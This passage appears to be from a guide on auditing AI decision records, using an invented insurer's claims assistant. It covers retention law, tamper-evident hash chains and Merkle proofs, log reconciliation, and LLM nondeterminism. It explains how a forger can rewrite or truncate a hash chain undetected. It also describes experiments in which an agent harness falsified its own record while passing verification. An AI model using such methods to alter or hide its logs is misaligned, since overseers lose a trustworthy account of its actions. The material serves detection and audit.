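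Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, which focuses on employers, gives the three-year period for keeping records and describes the law's standard for human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and may not default to the automated output. This standard is another reason to record what the reviewer opened. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the record-keeping duty. The attorney general must also adopt rules clarifying the law's disclosure requirements by 1 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

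### The seven years attributed to Sarbanes-Oxley

SEC Rule 2-06 requires the accountant who audits or reviews a company's financial statements to keep the working papers for seven years. The accountant must also keep other documents that were part of the audit work and contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data related to it. This rule is the source of the common claim that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies to keep AI logs for seven years, although it binds the accountant rather than the company.

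A company's own AI logs don't fall under this rule just because the company is listed. If the external auditor copies some of them as evidence that a control worked, the auditor must keep those copies for seven years, but the copying doesn't bring the company's originals under the rule.

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a company's management must keep evidence that reasonably supports its annual assessment of internal control over financial reporting. If management relies on an AI system for one of those controls, as COSO defines the term, that evidence would include records from the system. The SEC's rules for management do not specify how many years to keep it. The Act also makes it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation.

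A company may still choose seven years, but it should present the period as its own choice and give its reasons. If an auditor finds "Sarbanes-Oxley" listed as the reason for keeping a chatbot's logs, probably nobody has read the rule, and the company may be holding personal data without a valid justification.

### The duty to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, lets organisations collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. People can ask organisations to erase their data, and organisations must protect whatever they keep. Stricter rules apply to health data, such as a diagnosis in a claim file.

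The AI Act doesn't override any of this. The 2026 amendment restates that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act, so a duty to keep logs doesn't give organizations general permission to keep whatever personal data might be useful.

The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs to comply with EU or national law, or to bring or defend legal claims. If the claimant in 2417 asks the insurer to erase the plumber's report while her complaint is open, the insurer can probably refuse because it needs the report to settle the dispute. Ten years later, with the dispute over and the time for lawsuits past, it would have a much weaker case for refusing. The possibility of a future audit is not a specific enough purpose to justify keeping a person's medical history.

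Security also gives the insurer a practical reason to delete records. A complete audit trail gathers details that were scattered across claim files and inboxes into one searchable place, which makes it valuable to thieves as well as investigators.

### When a court orders everything kept

The best-known conflict between these duties arose in the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT's outputs for copies of their articles, and worried that users who had obtained such copies would delete their chats, which OpenAI would then normally remove from its systems within 30 days.

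On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those it would delete because of a user's request or a privacy law. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and much of the traffic from businesses that used OpenAI's models in their own software. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store none of their data. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

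The parties later agreed to end the general duty, and Wang approved the agreement on 9 October 2025. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new chats from 26 September onward, except from accounts the publishers had identified. It still had to keep what it had already saved. In November, at the publishers' request, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

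For more than four months, the company kept data that users had tried to delete, although hardly any of those users had anything to do with the lawsuit. The publishers' concern was also legitimate, because nobody can recover deleted evidence. A company can reduce the damage from such an order if its systems can suspend deletion for a defined group of records. If they can only switch deletion on or off for everyone, its lawyers will struggle to offer the court a narrower option.

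A lawsuit against an AI vendor can change how long the vendor keeps the prompts of an organisation that uses its model. The insurer could ask for a contract under which the vendor stores nothing, but the insurer would then have the only copy of the evidence. Under the 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office may also order companies to retain data and documents when it directly supervises certain AI systems.

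### Ways to keep evidence and limit exposure

An insurer can combine several methods of protecting personal data in its records, and each costs the investigator something.

Redaction removes sensitive details before the software writes the log, for example by replacing each name with a code and each diagnosis with the word "diagnosis". But if the model refused a claim because it misread the diagnosis, the investigator can no longer see the mistake. She also can't check the redacted text against a hash of the original. If the software always uses the same code for the same person, she can connect two claims from one customer, but the GDPR still treats such codes as personal data if somebody can trace them back to that person. Automatic redaction also misses some details, so the insurer still has to protect the redacted log.

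With separate keys, the insurer encrypts the text of each claim and stores the key elsewhere. When the retention period ends, it destroys the key, which makes every copy of the text unreadable, including copies on old backup tapes that are hard to edit. The rest of the record remains, so the investigator can still see that a decision took place and which configuration was live. But she can't recover the text if someone destroys the wrong key. Searching thousands of claims for a phrase is also slow, because the software has to decrypt each one. The insurer should check with its data protection officer that destroying the key will count as erasure.

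Tiered access keeps the content intact and limits who can read it. Engineers might see times, errors and configuration numbers, while an investigator needs a second person's approval to open the text of a claim. Waiting for approval delays her, perhaps by a day per request, and she must also know which records to ask for. If she can open only claim 2417, she won't discover that the missing page affected other claimants. The access rules should therefore let her search the structured fields of all claims, such as configuration and number of pages, before she requests the text of any.

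A legal hold suspends deletion for records that a dispute or investigation may need. Records left out of the hold may be deleted before the investigator can use them. For claim 2417, the hold should cover configuration C-41 and its approval, the policy wording of March 2026, and the other claims with long attachments that went through C-41, as well as the claim file. Each hold needs an owner, a reason and a review date, because people forget to end holds. Once the owner releases a hold, the software should delete any record whose normal retention period has already ended.

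For the claims assistant, separate keys and tiered access seem better than redaction for claim texts, because the investigator may need the exact words. Redaction suits the copies that engineers and most auditors use.

### A schedule for the claims assistant

Suppose the invented insurer operates in a country where customers have six years to sue over a contract, as they generally do in Ireland. It adds a year because a lawsuit filed on the last day may take months to reach it. Its lawyers and data protection officer then agree on this schedule:

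| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output and decision records, without the claim's text | Seven years after the last decision on the claim | A customer may sue, and the insurer must be able to show who decided and how |
| Text and documents of claims refused or paid in part | The same seven years | The investigator needs to see what the model received |
| Text and documents of claims paid in full | Three years after payment | Auditors need time to look for wrongful payments, but the customer has little left to dispute |
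| Configurations, approvals, test results and old policy wordings | Until the last output record that refers to them expires | Without them, nobody can interpret the output record |
| Engineers' traces of delays and errors, without claim text | Six months | Finding faults |
| Auditors' own copies | Two years after the audit closes, with names removed | Supporting the audit's conclusions |
| Anything under a legal hold | Until its owner releases it, or its normal period ends if that is later | The dispute or investigation |

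The starting point of each period matters as much as its length. The manager approved configuration C-41 on 2 March 2026, and it stayed live until 28 April. If the software counted seven years from the approval, it would delete the configuration on 2 March 2033, eight weeks before the records of the last claims that used it expire. The claims department also must not delete the plumber's report for claim 2417 after five years under some older rule, because the claim's output record contains only a hash of the report.

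Storage space hardly affects these choices. If the insurer stores each policy document once and leaves the attachments in the claim file, each of the assistant's own records takes about 60 kilobytes. At 40,000 records a month, that is 2.4 gigabytes a month, or about 202 gigabytes over seven years, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

The shorter period for fully paid claims reduces this further. If 32,000 of the 40,000 monthly claims are paid in full, and text accounts for 55 of the 60 kilobytes, deleting that text after three years saves about 84 gigabytes. This saves almost no money, but a thief who copied the archive would get the text of 1.5 million fewer claims.

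The auditor should test whether records are kept for their full period and deleted when it ends. For the first test, she can sample decisions close to the end of their period and ask staff to retrieve the complete records, including the configuration and the policy wording. For the second, she can take a list of claims whose period has ended and search for any text that is still stored without a hold. Deletion usually works in the main database, so she should focus on backups, the vendor's logs, exported spreadsheets and test systems. She could start with the 200 old claims that the developer used to test C-41.

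## Checking that the log is complete and unaltered

An investigator can't rely on a seven-year archive if the software failed to write some records or somebody later edited others. A log is complete if it has an entry for every event it should cover, and it has integrity if nobody has changed or removed entries since the software wrote them. Cryptography can help an auditor check integrity but not completeness, because an event that was never logged has no entry to check. To find missing events, the auditor needs a second record from another source.

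### How a hash chain works

The output record for claim 2417 contains a hash of the plumber's report. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 64-character code. With a good hash function, it is impractical to find a second text with the same code.

A hash chain links each log entry to the one before it. The software puts the previous entry's hash in front of the new entry's text and hashes the two together, so hash 2 = H(hash 1, text 2), where H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value instead.

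Suppose the invented insurer's log has three entries about claim 2417. The hashes here are invented too, and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R-118 opens claim 2417 | 0000 | a31f |
| 2 | R-118 opens the claim form only | a31f | 7c02 |
| 3 | R-118 refuses the claim | 7c02 | e94d |

After the complaint, somebody changes entry 2 to "R-118 opens the claim form and the plumber's report". The auditor's software checks the chain from the beginning:

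1. It hashes 0000 with the text of entry 1 and gets a31f, which matches the log.
2. It hashes a31f with the new text of entry 2 and gets 58b6. The log has 7c02, so verification fails at entry 2.

A more careful forger would also replace 7c02 with 58b6 as entry 2's own hash. Entry 2 then passes, but entry 3 still lists 7c02 as the previous hash, so verification fails there instead. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later entry.

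### Rewriting the chain and cutting off its end

Someone who controls the whole log can easily recalculate the later entries, because the hash function is public. The forger lists 58b6 as the previous hash in entry 3, calculates a new final hash, say 1d7e, and the chain passes verification. The auditor can detect this only if she knows that the final hash used to be e94d. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges this limit and lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage.

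Removing the newest entries takes even less work. If a forger deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still match each other, so the forger has nothing to recalculate. The log passes verification even though it no longer contains the refusal.

Replaying the hash chain in Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail does not show whether the newest entries have been deleted, although they write that auditors can use it to confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail. Their verifier starts from a fixed value, recalculates each hash, and reports how many events it checked and where it found the first mismatch. It would catch a deletion at the beginning or in the middle, but if the last hundred entries are missing, it stops a hundred entries sooner and finds no mismatch. They do say that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log", but that is little help to an auditor if the stored log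 has been shortened. They also suggest anchoring the trail with an outside timestamping or transparency service, which would let an auditor detect truncation of anything written before the last anchor.

*Agent Flight Recorder* tests this weakness by editing or deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A plain hash chain revealed the change at every position except the last event in the log.

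An auditor can run a similar test in a few minutes. She copies the log, deletes the last ten entries from the copy and runs the insurer's verifier on it. If the copy passes, she asks who outside the logging team holds the latest hash and whether anybody compares it with the log. The insurer could send internal audit the latest hash and the number of entries every night. Somebody could still remove entries made since the last message, which could cover up to 1,900 claims for the claims assistant. Sending the hash every hour would reduce this to about 240.

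### Signatures, Merkle trees, timestamps and write-once storage

A digital signature requires a secret key to make and a matching public key to check. If the logging software signs each entry, a forger who can edit the file but doesn't have the secret key can no longer recalculate the chain. This protection fails if the secret key is stored on a server the forger controls. Signing each entry also doesn't reveal that the last entries are missing.

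Amazon's cloud business, AWS, combines signatures with a chain in CloudTrail, which logs activity in a customer's account. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, an hourly digest file lists the log files delivered in the past hour, their hashes and the previous digest's signature. The validation command starts with the newest digest in the requested period and works backwards, and AWS says the command reports a missing or invalid digest as a period it cannot validate. It checks only log files that a digest lists. It also prints the requested period and the period for which it found results, which the auditor should compare.

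Hash chains become slow to use as they grow. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that proving a random event was in a chain of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes of data. Their prototype needed 3 kilobytes for the same proof because it used a kind of Merkle tree.

To build a Merkle tree, software hashes each log entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates issued to an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines two kinds of proof and illustrates them with a tree of seven entries.

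An **inclusion proof** shows that the tree contains a particular entry. To check the fourth of the seven entries, the auditor needs three other hashes: the third entry's, the first pair's and the combined hash of the last three entries. She combines the third and fourth entries' hashes, combines the result with the first pair's hash to get the hash of the first four entries, and combines that with the hash of the last three to get the root. If this root matches the one she already holds, the entry is in the log. She doesn't need to read any other entry. For a log of 41,000 entries, the proof needs at most 16 hashes, about half a kilobyte.

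A **consistency proof** shows that a newer log still contains an older one unchanged. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has seven. She needs only the combined hash of the three new entries, which she hashes together with her saved root. The result won't match the new root if somebody has since edited or removed one of the first four entries.

Both proofs depend on the auditor having a genuine root. A dishonest log operator could show one version of the tree to the auditor and another to a regulator, so Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a trusted third party. Auditors can reduce the need for that trust by comparing the roots they have received. Somebody also has to run the checks, because tampering goes undiscovered in a log that nobody examines, as Crosby and Wallach point out.

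To get an external timestamp, the insurer sends a hash to an outside authority, which signs it together with the time. The authority receives only the hash, not the medical report. If the insurer had obtained a timestamp for claim 2417's decision record in March, the claimant could be confident that nobody wrote the record in November to answer her complaint. The timestamp would not show that the record was true when the insurer wrote it.

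Write-once storage blocks any change or deletion until a set date, so it can prevent damage that the other measures only detect. The auditor should check whether an administrator can shorten the lock or delete the whole storage account. If the lock is too long, the insurer can't delete medical data when its retention period ends. *aiAuthZ* avoids this problem by calculating its chain from content hashes and decisions instead of the encrypted content, so the organisation can erase a claim's text after three years and still verify the chain.

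Few insurers would need all of these. *Agent Flight Recorder* concludes that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audit. It reserves public blockchains, ledgers that many independent computers maintain, for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. This seems right for the claims assistant, since the auditor can hold the latest hash herself at no cost. Adding an external timestamp would cost little and would help in disputes with claimants, who have no reason to trust the insurer's auditor.

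### What the protection costs

A manager may object that all this hashing will slow the system down. Recent measurements give little support for that:

| Proposal | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log |
| *Agent Flight Recorder*, with its hashes on a blockchain | An estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself |
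| *AuditWeave* (2026), for AI-assisted and data workflows | 93 times the cost of adding events to a plain list, but still about 44,600 events a second on one processor core |
| *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), for small connected devices | More than 130,000 entries a second |

The slow step is waiting until each record is safely on disk. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, cites a prototype that handled about 27,000 requests a second when it held records in memory, and 242 when it forced each one to disk. A system that doesn't wait can lose its most recent records in a crash, and a hash chain doesn't reveal when records are missing from its end.

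Shaw tested a system that decides whether an agent may take an action and waits for the database to save the record before returning the decision. Over 70 runs with 155,946 requests, Shaw caused 13 kinds of failure, such as database crashes and full storage. Every decision that reached the agent's side had a record. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed each record before the data was on disk. Over five runs, the database lost the records of seven decisions when it crashed, but every hash chain still verified.

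Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision. One customer could make about 58 decisions a second on a single laptop. The hypothetical claims assistant handles roughly one claim every 15 seconds of the working day, so the delay would not be a problem for the insurer.

If the system can't save a record, the agent's software either refuses the action or lets it proceed and notes that nobody checked it. The insurer decided earlier that its cancellation agent, also invented, must not cancel a policy before the software has saved the record, so it needs the setting that refuses the action. The product that Shaw tested lets the action proceed by default. An auditor who reads only the policy document would miss that default.

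The test also produced 287 recorded decisions for which the agent's side received no answer, and 4,548 that reached it after its deadline. A log entry showing that a cancellation was permitted therefore doesn't prove that the cancellation happened.

### Comparing the log with other records

The auditor tests completeness by reconciliation, matching the log against records that somebody else produced for another purpose. She has three possible sources of such records for the claims assistant.

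| Second record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count at the gateway, the server that passes calls to the vendor | Calls that the insurer's software made but didn't log | Calls that went around the gateway |
| Vendor's bill | Calls from anywhere in the insurer's account, including ones that went around the gateway | Calls that the vendor doesn't charge for, and calls from other accounts |
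| Payments and refusals in the claims system | Decisions without an output record | Outputs that led to no decision |

Suppose the vendor bills the insurer for 41,260 calls in one month. The calls outnumber the 40,000 claims because the software sometimes retries and reviewers sometimes ask for a second recommendation. The log has 41,015 output records, so 245 records, or 0.6%, are missing.

Before treating this as a finding, the auditor rules out differences in counting. The vendor's month may end at midnight in another time zone, or the bill may include calls from a test system that uses the same account. She also matches individual request identifiers, because missing and duplicate entries can offset each other in the totals. If the log had 300 missing calls and 55 duplicate entries, the difference would still be 245. An entry that matches no billed call also needs an explanation, since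 somebody may have invented it.

If all 245 recommendations really are missing, it matters a great deal which ones they are. If they are spread evenly over the month's 168 working hours, about one or two are missing from each hour, perhaps because of brief network faults, and the log still gives a fair picture of the month. Even if every missing recommendation were wrong, the error rate would rise by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

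But 245 calls is also almost exactly what the assistant handles in one working hour. If the missing calls all come from a single Tuesday afternoon, somebody may have switched logging off, and the auditor should find out who was working on the system and what they changed.

The gaps could instead cluster in one kind of claim, for example because the logging software drops entries above a certain size. If the insurer received 700 claims with very long attachments that month and all 245 gaps are among them, the log is missing 35% of those claims. The auditor then can't support a conclusion about claims with very long attachments, which configuration C-41 mishandled, even though the overall figure is only 0.6%.

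The auditor can't get a missing call's claim type from the log, so she has to use other records. The gateway or the vendor's usage export may give the time and size of each missing call, and the claims system lists decisions that have no matching output record. With these she can count the gaps by hour, claim type, configuration and reviewer. She should also promptly ask the vendor for its copies of the missing calls, because it may delete them within weeks.

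Missing records also affect the samples she draws for other tests. If she picks 60 claims at random from the log, the sample can't include any that the software failed to log. Drawing the sample from the claims system's list of payments and refusals avoids this.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a formal reason for requiring a second record. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. If the agent and the team that runs it write all the records, they could leave out an unapproved email, and the records would look the same as if it had never been sent. No sound method can therefore confirm the claim from those records alone. Disproving the claim takes only one email confirmed as sent and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it.

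An auditor who finds an extra event can't always tell who caused it. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, an agent's signed log passes verification and contains three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the question undecided until another record identifies the sender, and recommends that auditors name the record that would have settled it.

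### Who controls the log

Someone may be able to switch off logging without anyone noticing, just as a supervisor in the payment audit could switch off the hold on large payments. The auditor should list every account that can stop logging, change what the software logs, shorten the retention period or delete entries, including those held by the vendor and the cloud provider.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing cloud services, reproduces NIST's security controls for logs in *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. These controls restrict the management of logging to a subset of privileged users and require an alert when logging fails. They also include storing logs on a physically separate system and requiring two people to authorise a deletion. Each organisation must decide details such as who receives the alert and how soon. A provider can meet every FedRAMP baseline without two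 of the strongest options, write-once hardware and two-person authorisation.

For the claims assistant, separation of duties means that nobody can both change the prompt and administer the log. Alerts about logging should go to someone who is neither a developer nor a log administrator, because an administrator who switches logging off is unlikely to report it. The auditor gets read-only access, which also protects her from the accusation that she altered the evidence. She can test the alert by asking staff to stop logging on a test copy and timing how long anyone takes to react.

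Clocks need checking as well, because an investigator combines entries from several systems. In claim 2417, the model recommended refusal at 10:14:07 and the reviewer refused the claim at 10:32:40. If the claims system's clock had been 20 minutes slow, the refusal would appear at 10:12:40, before the recommendation, and the investigator might conclude that the reviewer decided without the AI. The University of Toronto's security controls call for systems to compare and synchronise their clocks with an authoritative source. Under FedRAMP's list, timestamps should also use Coordinated Universal Time or state the offset from it, because local time repeats an hour when the clocks go back in autumn.

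### When an agent writes its own log

An agent usually runs inside a harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record, and an outsider could not check that record without trusting the harness.

The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its record in 28 runs. It left out a model reply in half the runs and invented a sentence in the other half. The chain passed verification all 28 times because the harness calculated correct hashes for the false entries.

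Logs can also be incomplete without bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and records neither it nor the rejection. In one set of 28 unmodified runs, 19 had incomplete records for this or a similar reason, and nothing in those records showed that anything was missing.

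Reading the record more carefully doesn't catch enough alterations. When Dai and colleagues altered records in one place, the best AI reader noticed about half of the changes with few false alarms, and a panel of human readers noticed 37%.

A second log worked much better. The researchers kept it where the harness could not write to it, and recorded the messages to and from the model and the programs run and files changed afterwards. Software then compared this log with the harness's record, which revealed entries that the harness had left out or invented. With rules fixed before the runs, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The model provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the second log exactly. The runs were coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes, so the rates may differ for a long-running insurance agent.

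The message log alone would have missed falsified test results. In a further experiment, the researchers changed failed test results into passes before they reached the model or the message log, so the log contained the same false results that the model received. The separate log of programs had recorded the failures, which revealed the change in all 11 cases.

The insurer should therefore deny its cancellation agent permission to edit or delete log entries, and should record the agent's calls at a gateway it can't bypass. The auditor can then compare the agent's own record with the gateway's log and with the policy system's list of cancelled policies.

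## Reconstructing a past decision and trying to reproduce it

A complete, unaltered log may still not explain a particular decision, because its records might not be linked to each other. The auditor can check this by reconstructing a few past decisions before a claimant or a court asks for one. Managers sometimes suggest replay as a shortcut, running the old input through the system again to see whether it produces the same output. Replay is useful, but it tests how the system behaves now, which may differ from how it behaved when it made the decision.

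### The walkthrough test

Auditors use the word "walkthrough" for following one transaction through every stage of a process. For the invented claims assistant, the test has five steps:

1. The auditor draws five decisions from different months, using the claims system's list of payments and refusals.
2. She traces each one backwards, from the letter or payment to the reviewer's decision, the model's output, the text the model received and the approval of the configuration.
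3. She traces it forwards, from the documents the claimant uploaded to the payment or refusal.
4. She times the work. Whoever does it should not have built the system, and may ask colleagues for records but not for their memories.
5. She scores the six questions that the investigator had to answer for claim 2417.

An auditor needs to trace in both directions. If the output record for claim 2417 had contained only the text sent to the model, without noting that the report had two pages, a backward trace would have found no mismatch. The auditor would have noticed the missing page only by starting from the claimant's upload and tracing forward.

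A question counts as answered if a record from the time settles it. It counts as inferred if the auditor has to deduce the answer from other records, in which case she writes down her assumption. Otherwise it is unanswerable. These are the invented results, with every question not listed scored as answered:

| Claim | Outcome | Inferred | Unanswerable | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1306, February | Paid in full | None | None | 35 minutes |
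| 2988, March | Refused | What the reviewer saw: the screen version is missing, but staff used only one that month | None | 50 minutes |
| 3540, April | Refused | None | What the system received | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 4102, June | Refused | Which configuration was live: the vendor returned only a general model name, but announced no change that month | None | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 4775, August | Paid in part | Who approved the configuration: the approver's name is on file, but her authority comes from an organisation chart | None | 1 hour |

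The gap in claim 4102 is realistic. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) reports 200 calls to "mistral-large-latest", and every response gave that same general name.

The attempt to reproduce the decision on claim 3540 fails because of the policy text. The output record refers to clause 6.1 in version 7 of the policy wording and contains a hash of the complete text sent to the model. The auditor fetches version 7, reassembles the text and recalculates the hash, but it doesn't match the recorded one. According to the document store's log, an employee corrected clause 6.1 on 12 May and saved the correction over version 7 instead of creating a new version.

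She looks for another copy. The insurer's backups go back only 90 days, and the vendor has deleted its record of the request. The customer's printed policy contains an older clause 6.1, so she tries that wording and hashes the text again. The hashes still don't match. The model may have received different words, or the two copies may differ only in their line breaks.

The auditor could answer 26 of the 30 questions directly from the records. If she reported this to the board as "87% answered", she would hide that the insurer can't say which rule the assistant was given when it recommended one of the three refusals. She can also search the output records for other claims that used the overwritten clause. If those include 310 refusals, nobody can fully reconstruct them either.

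Five claims are too few to estimate how often reconstruction fails. That estimate requires the sample of 60 in the insurer's retrieval criterion. One failure is still enough for a finding here, because anyone who can edit the document store can cause it again. Each claim took an average of 83 minutes to reconstruct, so 60 complaints a month would take about half of one employee's working time.

### Why the same request can get a different answer

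If the insurer ran claim 3540 again, a second refusal wouldn't confirm the first, because the rerun would use the corrected clause instead of the old one. Even if the insurer could restore the whole original configuration, the output might differ.

A language model generates its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "refuse" has a probability of 70% and "pay" has 30%, about three runs in ten will recommend payment.

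Temperature is a setting that changes these odds before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 1, nothing changes. At T = 0.5, the two probabilities become 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.3² = 0.09, so the probability of "refuse" rises from 70% to 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. At temperature 0, the software picks the likeliest token, which ought to give the same response every time.

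It often doesn't, because computers round. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, illustrates this with numbers that keep only three digits, so that 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. Rounding of this kind makes the order of addition matter. Take the numbers 1,230, 4 and 4:

- Starting with the large number, 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again.
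- Starting with the small numbers, 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

Real systems keep more digits, but they also perform a huge number of additions for each token. If "refuse" and "pay" have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and every later token is then based on a different text.

The order of addition changes because servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the software may split long sums differently for small and large batches to keep the chip's processors busy. Thinking Machines Lab found that the cause was not processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. The same batch gives the same result every time, but customers can't control which other requests arrive, so an insurer can't recreate the load on its vendor's server at 10:14 on 9 March.

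To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant routines, which add up numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

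This took more computing time. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

The first difference in the experiment was only in wording, since Queens is in New York City. An auditor who replays a claim should likewise compare the recommendations first, and not treat every changed sentence as a changed decision.

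Decisions in borderline cases are the least likely to be reproduced. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied across repeated runs on several chips and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A rerun should therefore usually give the same recommendation for a clear-cut claim, but may well give a different one for a borderline claim.

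### How often outputs repeat

Setting the temperature to 0 makes outputs much more repeatable. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of gpt-4o-mini's runs and 9% of llama3.1-8b's gave distinct outputs at temperature 0, while almost every run gave a new text at 0.7. Slightly changing the inputs at temperature 0 raised the figures to 57% and 27%. A system that always gives the same output for the same input may still treat two similar claims differently.

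*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on financial tasks, with 16 runs under each set of conditions. At temperature 0, two small models gave identical outputs every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5% of runs. The paper concludes that models of this size are unsuitable for regulated work.

That conclusion goes too far because it rests on a single model of that size. Sixteen identical runs out of 16 are also compatible with a true rate as low as 81%. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation of a widely used serving program, lists GPT-OSS-120B among the models whose output tested as deterministic. The poor result may therefore come from how the model was served rather than from its size.

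For an auditor, repeated decisions matter more than repeated wording. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 as agents on 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases, three times each. On average, 94–95% of runs gave the most common decision for their case. But a case still scores 67% when one of its three runs gives a different decision, so an average of 94% could mean that about one case in six had inconsistent decisions.

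The agents repeated their steps much less often than their decisions. When Khatchadourian also compared the agents' tool calls, including the inputs and results, agreement fell to 45–52%. In one case, an auditor comparing only the decisions would have missed a difference between runs. Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the problem all three times. But in the first run it searched for earlier fixes using a slightly different phrase and found nothing. In the other two runs it found a record of 50 similar cases.

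Agreement also doesn't show that the record is complete. In a separate test with 48 runs, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from every record, and then all the calls. The altered records still agreed perfectly. A check for required tools detected the deletions in half the runs, and a comparison with a second log detected them in all 48.

### Where deterministic serving is available

An organisation that runs an open model on its own hardware can now switch on batch invariance in vLLM. As of late 2026 the feature is still in beta, supports certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and may slow the system down. It doesn't require temperature 0. If the seed (the number that starts the random draws) is fixed, the software makes the same draws each time, so the output should also repeat at a temperature of 0.7. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*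 (2025) describes a similar mode in another serving program.

The guarantee covers changes in batch size but not in equipment. Thinking Machines Lab notes that results can differ between chips and software versions, so an insurer that wants to replay a decision years later must record the chip and software version used and keep a working machine that has both.

Customers of hosted models generally have less control:

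- Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs customers to leave out the temperature and two related sampling settings altogether.
- For models that accept a temperature, RubyDoc.info's *Method*, a reference page for Anthropic's software library, states that results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0.
- OpenAI's GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Three runs of that study's task still had similar success rates, close to 96%.
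- The services that *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* tested, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral, did not disclose the default sampling settings they applied.

The insurer could therefore get exact replay by moving the claims assistant to an open model on its own machines, but exact replay alone would be a poor reason to move. A deterministic system can wrongly refuse the same claim every time, and the insurer might have to accept a less capable model. Storing the outputs properly would be cheaper.

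### How to read repeated replays

The stored output is the evidence of what the model recommended in March. A replay can support or weaken an explanation of why the model recommended it, but it can't replace the stored output. If the insurer has lost the output, 20 matching replays show what the model probably recommended, and the auditor should score the question as inferred.

The auditor first has to establish that the replay uses the old configuration, and logged settings can mislead her. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), the logs recorded a temperature of 0 for the Claude models, although the software had never sent them one. The same software substituted a default decision whenever it couldn't find a valid one in a model's response, and the logs didn't distinguish these defaults from the models' own decisions. An auditor should therefore check the request actually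 sent and the raw response, not just summary fields.

An agent also needs a safe place to run, because replaying the insurer's hypothetical cancellation agent against the live policy system might cancel the policy again. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, which uses stored tool responses. A controlled replay is closer to the original conditions, but the agent may make a call that has no stored response. The auditor has to decide beforehand how to handle such a call, for example by stopping the run and counting it as incomplete.

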